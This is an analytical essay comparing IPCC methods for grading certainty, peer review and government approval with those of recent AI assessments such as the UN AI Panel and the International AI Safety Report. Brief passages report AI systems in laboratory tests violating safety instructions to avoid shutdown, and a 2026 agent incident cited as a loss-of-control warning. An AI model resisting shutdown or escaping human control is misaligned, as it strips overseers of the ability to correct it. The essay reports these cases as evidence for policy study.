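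O'Reilly regards some of the objections as cynical attempts to delay the session or get rid of awkward findings. The scales give delegates a respectable reason to object, but they also help authors answer by turning a dispute about an adjective into a question about evidence, as happened with the German request. More may be lost unseen before the session, because authors who expect a fight sometimes leave a contentious finding in the long report and keep it out of the summary.

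The scales also favour some kinds of research over others. An anthropological study of how a community copes with drought, for example, may contain useful knowledge that nobody can sensibly grade as "likely". If key findings must carry a grade, such studies are less likely to contribute to them. One expert who answered Kause and colleagues' survey asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

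### Proposals for a new scale

Several people who wrote the 2010 note have since proposed replacing the confidence levels. As Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe the plan, authors would label the state of scientific understanding as limited, emerging, medium, divergent or robust, and keep using the same likelihood words. The labels would not be ranked. The most useful addition is "divergent", for subjects on which researchers have plenty of evidence but still disagree. At present, a finding on such a subject may get the same "medium confidence" as one on which the few existing studies agree, although researchers would need to resolve a dispute in the first case and collect more data in the second.

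The Sixth Assessment Report kept the old scales and added a diagram to explain the steps. Experts could comment on the first draft of the seventh report's physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026, according to the IPCC (2026). Changing the vocabulary at this stage would force authors to regrade findings they have already drafted. It would also make the new report harder to compare with earlier ones, because a reader who saw "medium confidence" change to "emerging" could not tell whether the evidence had changed or only the words. Printing the percentages beside the likelihood terms would cause neither problem.

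## Grading findings about AI by the same scales

The two AI assessments express certainty in ordinary English. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined no terms for confidence or likelihood in its preliminary report of July 2026. Bengio and colleagues didn't define any in the summary or introduction of the 2026 Safety Report either, where readers would look for them. Readers therefore have to judge for themselves how much certainty words such as "may" and "likely" express.

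### Certainty in ordinary English

The UN AI Panel uses "may" for claims of very different strength. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also writes that AI "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" for some researchers who screen scientific papers. Researchers can measure workloads, but nobody can put a reliable probability on the catastrophe. Later in the report, the panel writes that AI "can cut" the screening work by the same 60%. A reader can't tell whether the panel was more confident in the result the second time or had only rephrased it.

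The wording on the pace of progress varies too. The summary describes AI's capabilities as "in some areas accelerating", and a later chapter describes them as "potentially accelerating". According to the heading of the chart that follows, they have "improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024".

Bengio and colleagues call all three of their paths to 2030 (slower, continued and accelerated progress) "plausible". The paths cover nearly everything that could happen, so the word rules out almost nothing, and it doesn't indicate which path is most probable. They also write that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour, but they give no success rate in that passage. In 2025, METR had put GPT-5's 50% time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time) at more than two hours, so "reliably"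 presumably means a success rate well above 50%.

The Safety Report is better at describing evidence and disagreement. It calls the evidence base "uneven" because there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the case for risks from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. IPCC authors also assess the type of evidence, but they do so for each finding rather than for a whole group of risks.

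The UK government said the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The first full edition did this for loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In the passage quoted by e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because of its severity. This would count as low agreement on the IPCC's grid.

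The UN AI Panel comes closer to using a scale. Near the end of its report, it lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs, productivity, biological misuse and the effectiveness of governance. The list divides findings into two grades, because readers may assume that the panel is confident about anything not on it. Two grades are too few for a report whose subjects range from benchmark scores to the future of democracy. The panel's later briefs do not clearly use a finer scale. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of a brief from November, introduces a finding about underrepresented languages with only "Evidence shows".

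### Four findings, graded as an illustration

An author team could apply the IPCC's procedure to the panel's findings without doing new research. The grades below only illustrate how this might work. A real team would decide its grades through discussion and write a traceable account of each.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood word allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled every four to seven months | Medium | Medium | Medium | No, because confidence is not high |
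| AI has reduced the employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Medium | Low | Low | No |
| AI lowers the expertise that a non-state group needs for biological misuse | Limited | Medium | Low | No |
| Existing governance instruments reduce the harm from AI | Limited | Low | None, only the words for evidence and agreement | No |

#### Task length

The panel cites "one study" of "certain software tasks" for the doubling. The evidence comes from METR's tests, which several outsiders have reanalysed. The panel's chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since then. It also shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The index supports the claim that progress has sped up, but it doesn't measure the length of tasks, so the evidence as a whole is medium.

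Researchers agree that growth has been fast but disagree about the rate. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which is below the panel's range of four to seven months.

Authors could reasonably have high confidence in a more modest claim, that task lengths have doubled at least once a year, on average, since 2019. The doubts about METR's human completion times matter less here, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. With high confidence, authors could also call the claim "very likely". Policymakers would get a less exact but more reliable figure.

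#### Young workers

The 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations comes from payroll records and could receive medium confidence as a measurement. But most readers want to know whether AI caused the fall, and other changes, such as higher interest rates and a slump in hiring by technology companies, may have affected the same occupations.

The Danish researchers linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found effects near zero. Their data ended earlier than the American data, and they did not focus on the youngest workers, so both studies could be right. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that fits both studies, with no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists still disagree about the cause, so the causal claim is graded low confidence.

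The panel's third claim, that the contrast shows institutions matter, rests on one study from each country, and the two studies used different methods. This is limited evidence, and IPCC authors would probably have to use only the summary words. Three sentences in the panel's report therefore contain a measurement, a suggested cause and a theory about institutions, and each deserves its own grade.

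#### Biological misuse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states as an established result that AI is reducing the skill needed to make and use bioengineered agents. It refers to studies but cites none, and it includes the claim in its list of areas without confident conclusions.

Some evidence is public. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. It remains hard to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back.

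Developers keep many of the details private for good security reasons, and a written test shows only indirectly what someone could do in a laboratory. Specialists broadly accept that AI makes the knowledge easier to obtain, but they disagree about how much this helps someone without practical skills. Because they can judge the direction of the effect but not its size, the IPCC's guidance allows a confidence level without a likelihood.

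#### Governance instruments

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments. Some have no tools for measuring results, and others measure only inputs. The panel calls the evidence of their real-world effectiveness "thin".

Authors could easily assign a confidence level to the wrong claim. They could have high confidence that the evidence is limited, because they looked and found little, but they have no basis for a confidence level on whether the instruments work.

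Elsewhere the panel calls current instruments "insufficient" and cites the Safety Report. To give a traceable account, the panel would have to explain how it reached this judgment with so little evidence about what the instruments achieve. The explanation may be simple, such as that nobody has yet written rules for some of the risks, but readers should not have to work it out.

### Where the scale helps and where it breaks down

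The panel states the biology finding as flatly as the rise in the best FrontierMath score from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. IPCC authors would state the scores without a qualifier, because anyone can check them, but would label the biology finding "low confidence". A minister who reads only the summary needs to see this difference.

None of the four findings qualifies for a likelihood word, so the confidence scale is more immediately useful to AI assessors than the likelihood scale. They could reserve the likelihood scale mainly for narrow claims about the past and for short-range forecasts by groups whose earlier forecasts have been scored.

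The jobs finding and the biology finding both received low confidence, but for different reasons. Economists have good jobs data from two countries and disagree about what the data mean, whereas outsiders have too little data on biology to have such a dispute. Some of the people who wrote the IPCC's guidance have since proposed the label "divergent", which would fit the jobs finding and show officials that they need a study to settle the dispute. For the biology finding, officials need access to tests that developers have already run.

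The grid works badly when experts disagree about what counts as evidence. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some researchers regard this as evidence of how future AI agents could behave, while others dismiss it because the situation was artificial. Authors who disagree about whether to count the tests can't agree on how much evidence there is. They could publish two grades, such as "medium evidence if laboratory tests count, limited if only real incidents do".

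The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face has narrowed this dispute somewhat. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release about the panel's September brief, Yoshua Bengio says that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Sceptics of artificial tests should give this incident more weight than test results, although it is a single case and people stopped the agents.

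A grade can also become outdated even if the authors judged the evidence correctly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, using evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later described the May-to-July incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control. The agents' behaviour did not disprove the February sentence, but a reader in September could not know whether "current systems" included those agents.

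The panel's figures became outdated quickly too. At the report's launch in July, a speaker for the panel said its numbers ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago", according to a UN transcript. The panel had written that if the trend continued, AI agents would "soon" complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. By November, the strongest models were finishing tasks that take people about a working week.

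Each grade should therefore include a date and the models it covers, as in "medium confidence, for models tested by May 2026". IPCC authors seldom need to add such details, because carbon dioxide will have the same effect on the climate next year.

### How medicine grades evidence

Many organisations, including the World Health Organization, rate medical evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which health researchers began to develop in 2000. Bommasani cites GRADE as an example of how more mature fields decide which evidence is good enough for policy.

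Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. In the standard version, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ from study to study without a good explanation
- indirect evidence, for instance from other kinds of patients
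- imprecise estimates
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

They can also raise the rating of observational studies, for example when an effect is very large.

The same study can receive quite different ratings under GRADE and the IPCC's grid. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but they underperformed in a later assessment. GRADE reviewers would initially rate this evidence as high certainty. They might lower the rating to moderate if a ministry in another country wanted to apply the findings to younger pupils. IPCC authors might call the evidence limited because it comes from only one study.

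A GRADE rating comes with reasons, which makes it more useful than a bare "low confidence". The two studies of jobs are observational, so their evidence would start at low and might fall to very low because their results are inconsistent. Suppose researchers ran an experiment in which novices attempted a harmless laboratory task with and without AI. The evidence would start at high and then fall, because the task is only an indirect guide to weapons development. An official who saw "low, because indirect" would know that repeating the experiment with more novices would not solve the problem.

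GRADE is designed mainly to compare the effects of different courses of action. It could help a government decide whether an AI tutor improves learning or an audit rule prevents accidents. It is less suited to trends such as the doubling of task lengths, and it ranks trials above other evidence, which is unhelpful where nobody could run one. Climate scientists have the same problem because they have no control planet to compare with Earth. AI assessors could keep the IPCC's confidence levels and borrow GRADE's list of reasons for raising or lowering confidence, which would add one phrase to each finding.

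### How American intelligence analysts state odds

Intelligence analysts often have to judge single events, such as whether one country will attack another. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

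US agencies now have a directive that ties seven steps of probability to fixed words. Several of the words also appear on the IPCC's scale, with different meanings:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even ("about as likely as not", "roughly even chance") | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

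The intelligence ranges meet at their edges but don't otherwise overlap, so an analyst who writes "likely" was not prepared to write "very likely". The IPCC's ranges do overlap, and an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but only "more likely than not" in a climate report.

Analysts can also give odds when their evidence is weak. They state their confidence separately, and the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Under these rules, someone assessing AI could estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year without having high confidence, which the IPCC's guidance would not allow.

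This freedom suits an analyst whose government has to decide quickly. It would suit the UN AI Panel less well, because its 40 members come from 37 countries and would have to agree on a number that few of them could defend with data. They could instead report a forecasting panel's odds and name it as the source. If they use likelihood words of their own, the IPCC's definitions are the better choice, since many governments already use them.

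### False precision and "low confidence"

One objection to grading is that it makes weak knowledge look exact. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI systems consistently answered about 10% when asked about this risk, although people disagree considerably about it. The systems referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, so their answer is unlikely to be an independent judgement. Someone who asked several of them might wrongly conclude that experts had reached a consensus.

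This is a good reason to use probabilities sparingly, but a much weaker reason to avoid confidence levels. "Medium confidence" is no more exact than "the evidence is mixed", and the IPCC's rules did not allow a probability for any of the four findings above.

Grades can still look more objective than they are, because one careful team might give the jobs finding low confidence and another might give it medium. Assessors could measure such disagreement by having two teams grade the same findings separately and publishing how often they agreed.

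Replacing numbers with words would not solve the problem, because readers interpret the words so differently. But research cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) shows that people with weak numerical skills often misinterpret numbers.

A more serious danger is that officials will read "low confidence" as "low risk". The phrase describes the strength of the evidence, but a busy official may take it as permission to ignore biological misuse. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a low-confidence judgement as a firm one. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and some headlines reported only that the agency favoured a laboratory leak.

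In its September brief, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. According to the UN press release, the brief does not treat this uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". AI assessments could include a similar sentence with every low-confidence finding about a grave risk, to guard against false reassurance.

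They could also grade the claim that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. The main claim in its example is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Confidence in this claim depends on confidence in the sub-claims and evidence that support it. If four independent sub-claims must all be true and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. Zero confidence would mean that the argument doesn't adequately support the claim, not that the system is certainly dangerous.

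"Low confidence that the system is safe" and "low confidence that it is dangerous" may describe the same lack of evidence, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. Grading both claims makes it harder for readers to pick the one they prefer.

Authors still judge the strength of the evidence when they leave out the grades. An author who writes "may" has already decided that the evidence doesn't justify "does", but the reader can't see why. The limits on a finding are also easily lost. In a news story about the UN report, Le Poidevin wrote that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months", omitting the panel's references to "one study" and "certain software tasks".

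Grades won't prevent bad summaries, since a journalist could have dropped "medium confidence" just as easily. They would still help officials who read the original, especially if the panel gave a reason for each grade. On biology, for example, the panel could have written that AI lowers the expertise needed for misuse (low confidence, because few of the tests are public), and that it had equally low confidence that the effect is small.

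## Review, government approval and independence

Authors who grade a finding may have missed a study or trusted their own work too much. IPCC reports therefore go through two rounds of outside review. Governments also approve each summary line by line. Neither of the AI assessments needs government approval, and critics disagree about whether this makes them more trustworthy or less.

### From nomination to final draft

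Governments influence an IPCC report before writing starts, because their delegates agree on its outline. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that delegates have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Under IPCC (2013) procedures, the bureau of each working group, which governments elect, selects the authors and may add experts whom nobody nominated. It should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. It should normally include two or more authors from developing countries. The bureau must report to the governments on how it chose.

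Experts review the first complete draft. Anyone with relevant expertise may register as a reviewer if they agree not to quote or circulate the text. The authors then revise the chapters and draft the summary, and experts and governments review both. Each government sends one combined set of comments. Governments later comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report:

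| | First draft | Second draft | Final government comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
| Mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis Report | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |

IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts, a requirement that produced more than 185,000 replies. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies after it releases the final report, so critics can check years later whether a reviewer raised an objection and how the authors answered it.

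Two to four review editors oversee each chapter. They can't be authors or reviewers of the text they oversee. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment, advise the authors on controversial points and send the governments a written report. The lead authors still have the final say, but they must record any scientifically valid view that can't be reconciled with the consensus.

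### How the glacier error passed review

The false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 went through all of these steps. It appeared in a chapter on Asia whose drafts had drawn 1,553 comments. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, the 2010 review of the IPCC's procedures, traced the error through the published record.

Six experts reviewed the passage in the first draft, and none criticised it. Reviewers made 12 comments on the second draft, two of which concerned the error. One reviewer pointed out that the text predicted both that the glaciers would disappear by 2035 and that they would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The writing team noted, "Missed to clarify this one". The other reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram range and cited papers suggesting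 that they were growing. The writing team noted that it had been unable to obtain the papers and would consider them for the final version. Neither comment led to a correction, and the review editors did not insist on one.

The Indian government also objected, calling the statement in the draft summary "a very drastic conclusion" and asking the writing team to support it with a reference or delete it. The team replied that it had removed the boxes and shortened the statements on each region. The claim did not reach the approved summary, but it stayed in the chapter and the technical summary, where almost nobody noticed it for nearly three years.

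In its statement of regret, the IPCC (2010) blamed "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures". This is partly right, since the rules already required authors to check such sources and answer such comments. But the case also shows that the total number of comments is a poor measure of a review's quality. Of the more than 1,500 comments on the chapter, only two from experts pointed to the error, and the authors acted on neither.

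### What changed after 2010

Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, requested the review in March 2010. A committee of 12 led by Harold Shapiro of Princeton University gathered the views of more than 400 people. It examined how the IPCC worked, not the climate science itself. The committee judged the process successful overall but found that even many participants didn't understand parts of it, such as how authors were chosen.

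Governments adopted many of the changes in 2011. At a session in Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures for preparing and reviewing reports. The IPCC also made the criteria for choosing authors part of its rules, adopted its first policy on conflicts of interest, and set up an executive committee to act between the yearly sessions. The InterAcademy Council had wanted the committee to include three independent members, including people from outside climate science, but the IPCC filled it with its own office-holders.

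Under a new protocol, anyone can report an error to the IPCC's secretariat. If the chapter's authors agree that they made one, they draft a correction. If they don't agree, two members of the bureau and at least one other expert examine the passage, and a continuing dispute goes to at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. The protocol covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add later research or reopen a difference of opinion.

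The IPCC did not adopt every proposal from the InterAcademy Council, which had advised review editors to pick out the most important comments. Authors could then answer those in detail and the rest briefly, with no written reply to purely editorial ones. Authors still reply to every comment, and the number of comments has more than doubled since the Fourth Assessment Report, which drew about 90,000. The glacier error supports the council's advice, because the two useful comments were handled as hurriedly as the trivial ones.

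The IPCC's review is also not fully independent, because the people in charge of a working group's report help choose the review editors who check it. At the US National Research Council, a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversees reviews and reports directly to the governing board. The InterAcademy Council suggested a similar arrangement for the IPCC but could not identify an outside body with the standing and staff to run it.

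### Line by line

IPCC rules set out three kinds of endorsement. Governments "approve" a Summary for Policymakers by discussing and agreeing on each line. They "adopt" the longer part of the Synthesis Report section by section. They only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through the wording. The full reports carry a notice on their covers that governments have not approved them in detail.

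About 300 delegates negotiated for eleven days in the session that approved the physical science summary in 2021, according to IISD's *IPCC Assessment of Climate Change Science Finds Many Changes Are Irreversible* (2021). Authors sit on a podium and answer requests for changes, while a screen shows the edits to each sentence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they may meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. Larger disputes go to a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak.

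If the dispute continues, the delegates can record a disagreement in a footnote or the minutes. They can also delete the sentence, which authors tend to resent. During the approval of the 2014 Synthesis Report, they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalls that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" after the authors threatened to resign, and reached an agreement the next day.

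Delegates can't easily impose a change that the authors reject, because that would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But authors are under pressure to compromise, and they have to defend each sentence to governments that may employ them.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Climate negotiators generally expect each other not to reopen findings they have all approved. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court because governments agreed to them. De Pryck finds that most government comments during approval make the summary clearer, and that some provide a "reality check" on abstract statements.

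Governments can still back away from what they approved. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. Approval discourages a government from disputing a finding only if the government would be embarrassed to do so.

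The most obvious drawbacks of government approval are the time it takes and the cautious wording it produces. Governments can also force a subject out entirely. In 2014 several governments objected to a graph in the mitigation summary that grouped emissions by countries' income, and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both could affect the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some frustrated authors called the result a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

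Some governments also have more influence than others. Sessions often end with an all-night meeting, and the InterAcademy Council observed that this favours large delegations and people with stamina. In the latest mitigation summary, authors were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government. A survey of people involved suggests that authors accommodate their governments more for the sake of their careers than because of direct pressure.

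Government approval doesn't always soften a summary. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the 2007 summary on impacts emphasized the harm from climate change more than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to. The InterAcademy Council thought the influence of governments with opposing interests might partly cancel out. It suggested approving summaries one section at a time, which would be quicker and leave less room for interference, but delegates still approve them line by line.

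### Two AI assessments without government approval

Governments have a say in both AI assessments, but mainly over who takes part:

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them | Appoint the 40 members through the General Assembly | Nominate representatives to an advisory panel |
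| Governments' role in the text | Comment on drafts, approve summaries and accept chapters | No approval | Comment on drafts through the advisory panel, without a veto |
| Treatment of disagreement | Authors record valid minority views, and governments can add footnotes | Members support a broad consensus, and none endorses every point | Writers explain disagreements and may record dissent |

The UN AI Panel's formula lets 40 people from very different fields publish on time, but readers can't tell which sentences most members support and which ones many merely tolerate. The members could easily fix this by voting anonymously on each main finding and printing the result. A finding that 38 members support deserves more weight than one that 23 support. The IPCC avoids votes, partly because its authors want a minority with good evidence to be able to persuade the rest. The panel could keep that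 advantage by voting only after the discussion and adding a few lines on the minority's reasons.

The Safety Report is closer to an IPCC report that has not gone through the government approval session. When the Irish representative complained that the interim version was too negative, the writers could weigh the argument on its merits. The Irish government could also ignore the finished text without contradicting anything it had signed.

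#### Political legitimacy against independence

Tony Oweke argues in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments use findings from a body that responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Scientists lose credibility if governments can influence the findings, but policymakers may find the results irrelevant if scientists work in complete isolation.

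Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, shows that the panel's independence was a political choice. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel guidance on its administration and governance, and they wanted a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed to keep technology companies at a distance, and governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors' money.

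The United States rejects the UN's role in AI governance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. After President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025, Bommasani had already suspected that the panel's role was at risk. The panel has gone ahead without American support, but the loss is serious because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all American companies and the panel has no legal right to their data.

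The American position is also an argument against introducing line-by-line approval now. American delegates, whose government denies the panel's authority, could hold up every sentence about American companies, and China's delegates could do the same for Chinese ones. Approval works at the IPCC because most governments want a report. The panel could instead invite governments to comment in writing and publish their comments with the replies. This would give developing countries some of the influence they asked for without letting any government block a finding, but it would not give governments the ownership that Pachauri described.

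Jackson and colleagues report that experts at the workshop on AI risk models liked the idea of one organisation combining the results of many independent models, as the IPCC does. But the experts expected even a well-designed body to face pressure from AI developers, who would push for conservative estimates of their systems' risks for commercial and geopolitical reasons. They warned that broad participation makes a body more legitimate but creates more opportunities for pressure, whereas a small specialist body may struggle to win trust or get access to data.

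They cite as a precedent the pressure on the IPCC from governments that preferred low estimates, and claim that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. The evidence for this is mixed. Past temperature projections were mostly accurate, and the clearest understatement concerned sea level, where the reports left out rapid ice flow because their authors couldn't assess it. Political pressure is a danger, but it doesn't explain every cautious estimate.

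#### Money and employers

In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab asked how the UN Scientific Panel on AI protects itself from companies and governments (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The panel's preliminary report names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. The researchers stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

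The researchers also note that the panel's secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and had wanted to draw on several UN agencies instead. The researchers disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

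Tucker and colleagues also find it inconsistent that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. One example they give is the doubling time for task lengths, which comes from METR, a group that relies on AI companies for free use of their models. The panel could hardly avoid such evidence, since little else exists, but it could label each figure by its source, such as a developer, an evaluator with company access or a team with no such ties.

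Many of the people who understand frontier models best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The limit of two members per affiliation prevents any one company from dominating but doesn't limit the industry as a whole. Excluding everyone with industry ties would deprive the panel of much of the practical knowledge it needs. The IPCC has faced a milder version of this problem. It has allowed oil company employees to serve as authors, though the large majority of authors come from universities and public institutes.

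International bodies handle declarations of interest differently. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable public database, which Tucker and colleagues consider the best model for the panel. They also want a committee with the power to exclude members from decisions in which they have a stake.

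The public database suits AI better than the IPCC's confidential system because industry ties are so common that readers need to see how they are spread among each chapter's writers. The disclosure forms should cover more than employment. An academic may own shares in an AI company, receive free computing power from it or depend on it for early access to its models, and may hesitate to write anything that puts that access at risk.

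Publishing the forms would take little time, but a rule on exclusion needs more thought. If Google's employees could not help assess Google's models, they could still explain how such models work and check the passage for factual errors, but someone without a stake would decide its conclusions.

#### A dispute over a definition

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the UN panel's description of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". He compares it with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy, but its 2023 revision dropped both references. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the panel's description mentions neither design nor objectives.

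Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out people makes it harder to hold developers responsible. He points out that the panel's own report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". He partly blames the influence of Bengio, whose warnings about AI systems acting in unexpected ways he considers free advertising for the industry.

The inconsistency he found is real, and the panel could correct it with a few words. The effect on responsibility is less certain. The AI Act's definition also omits human-defined objectives, yet the Act puts legal duties on the companies that provide AI systems. Much of the panel's wording follows the OECD's 2023 text, which weakens the case that it reflects Bengio's views.

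The workshop's experts expected companies to play down the risks of AI, whereas Salvaggio thinks that talk of extreme risk benefits them. Both could be true of different companies, or of the same company when it addresses regulators and investors. An assessor therefore can't correct for industry influence by raising or lowering every estimate of risk. It is more useful to show who wrote a passage, who objected and how the authors replied. If the panel had published a draft of its definition for comment, Salvaggio could have raised his objection before the report came out, and the members would have had to answer it.

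### Consensus at a research conference

Bommasani's proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS would exclude governments. He would leave the Safety Report to synthesise evidence, because its writers already need many months for that. He also considers the international AI summits too political. The American vice president told the 2023 summit that all the risks of AI needed attention, and her successor told the 2025 summit he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

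He suggests starting with three small trials. A standing working group of AI researchers and policy specialists would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. For one year, the conference would also accept papers in a special track on AI policy, including surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence. Researchers would also debate a disputed question at the conference, and organisers would survey participants before and afterwards to see how far they agree.

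Bommasani expects critics to say that AI researchers disagree too much for this to work. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people can agree on how to investigate a question before they agree on the answer. For example, experts still dispute how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights, but many accept that they should measure the marginal risk, which is the danger publication adds beyond what people could already do without the model.

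A search for consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report because experts disagree most about those. The working group would therefore need to publish minority views even when it agreed on a main conclusion.

Industry ties would be at least as common as on the UN AI Panel, and Bommasani notes that they extend to the conference's leadership. Organisers could check for this influence simply by reporting the survey answers separately for academics, company employees and others. If the groups agreed, readers would have less reason to suspect the sponsors. If company researchers were much less worried about a risk than academics, readers would know to ask whether the reason was inside knowledge or self-interest.

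NeurIPS is best suited to narrow technical questions. Bommasani proposes starting with two: which tests measure a model's abilities well enough for use in policy, and whether laws should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Some researchers support compute thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and a third group would combine them with other measures. A working group might not settle the disagreement, but it could establish how many experts hold each view and what evidence would change their minds.

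## Keeping an assessment current when the subject changes within months

IPCC reports take years, partly because so many people review them. Work on the sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors, as Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) recount in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*. The seventh will end in 2029 or 2030. The two AI assessments come out much more often:

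| | Full assessment | Publications in between |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Every five to seven years | Special reports and reports on methods |
| UN AI Panel | Every year | Thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | Every year | Key Updates |

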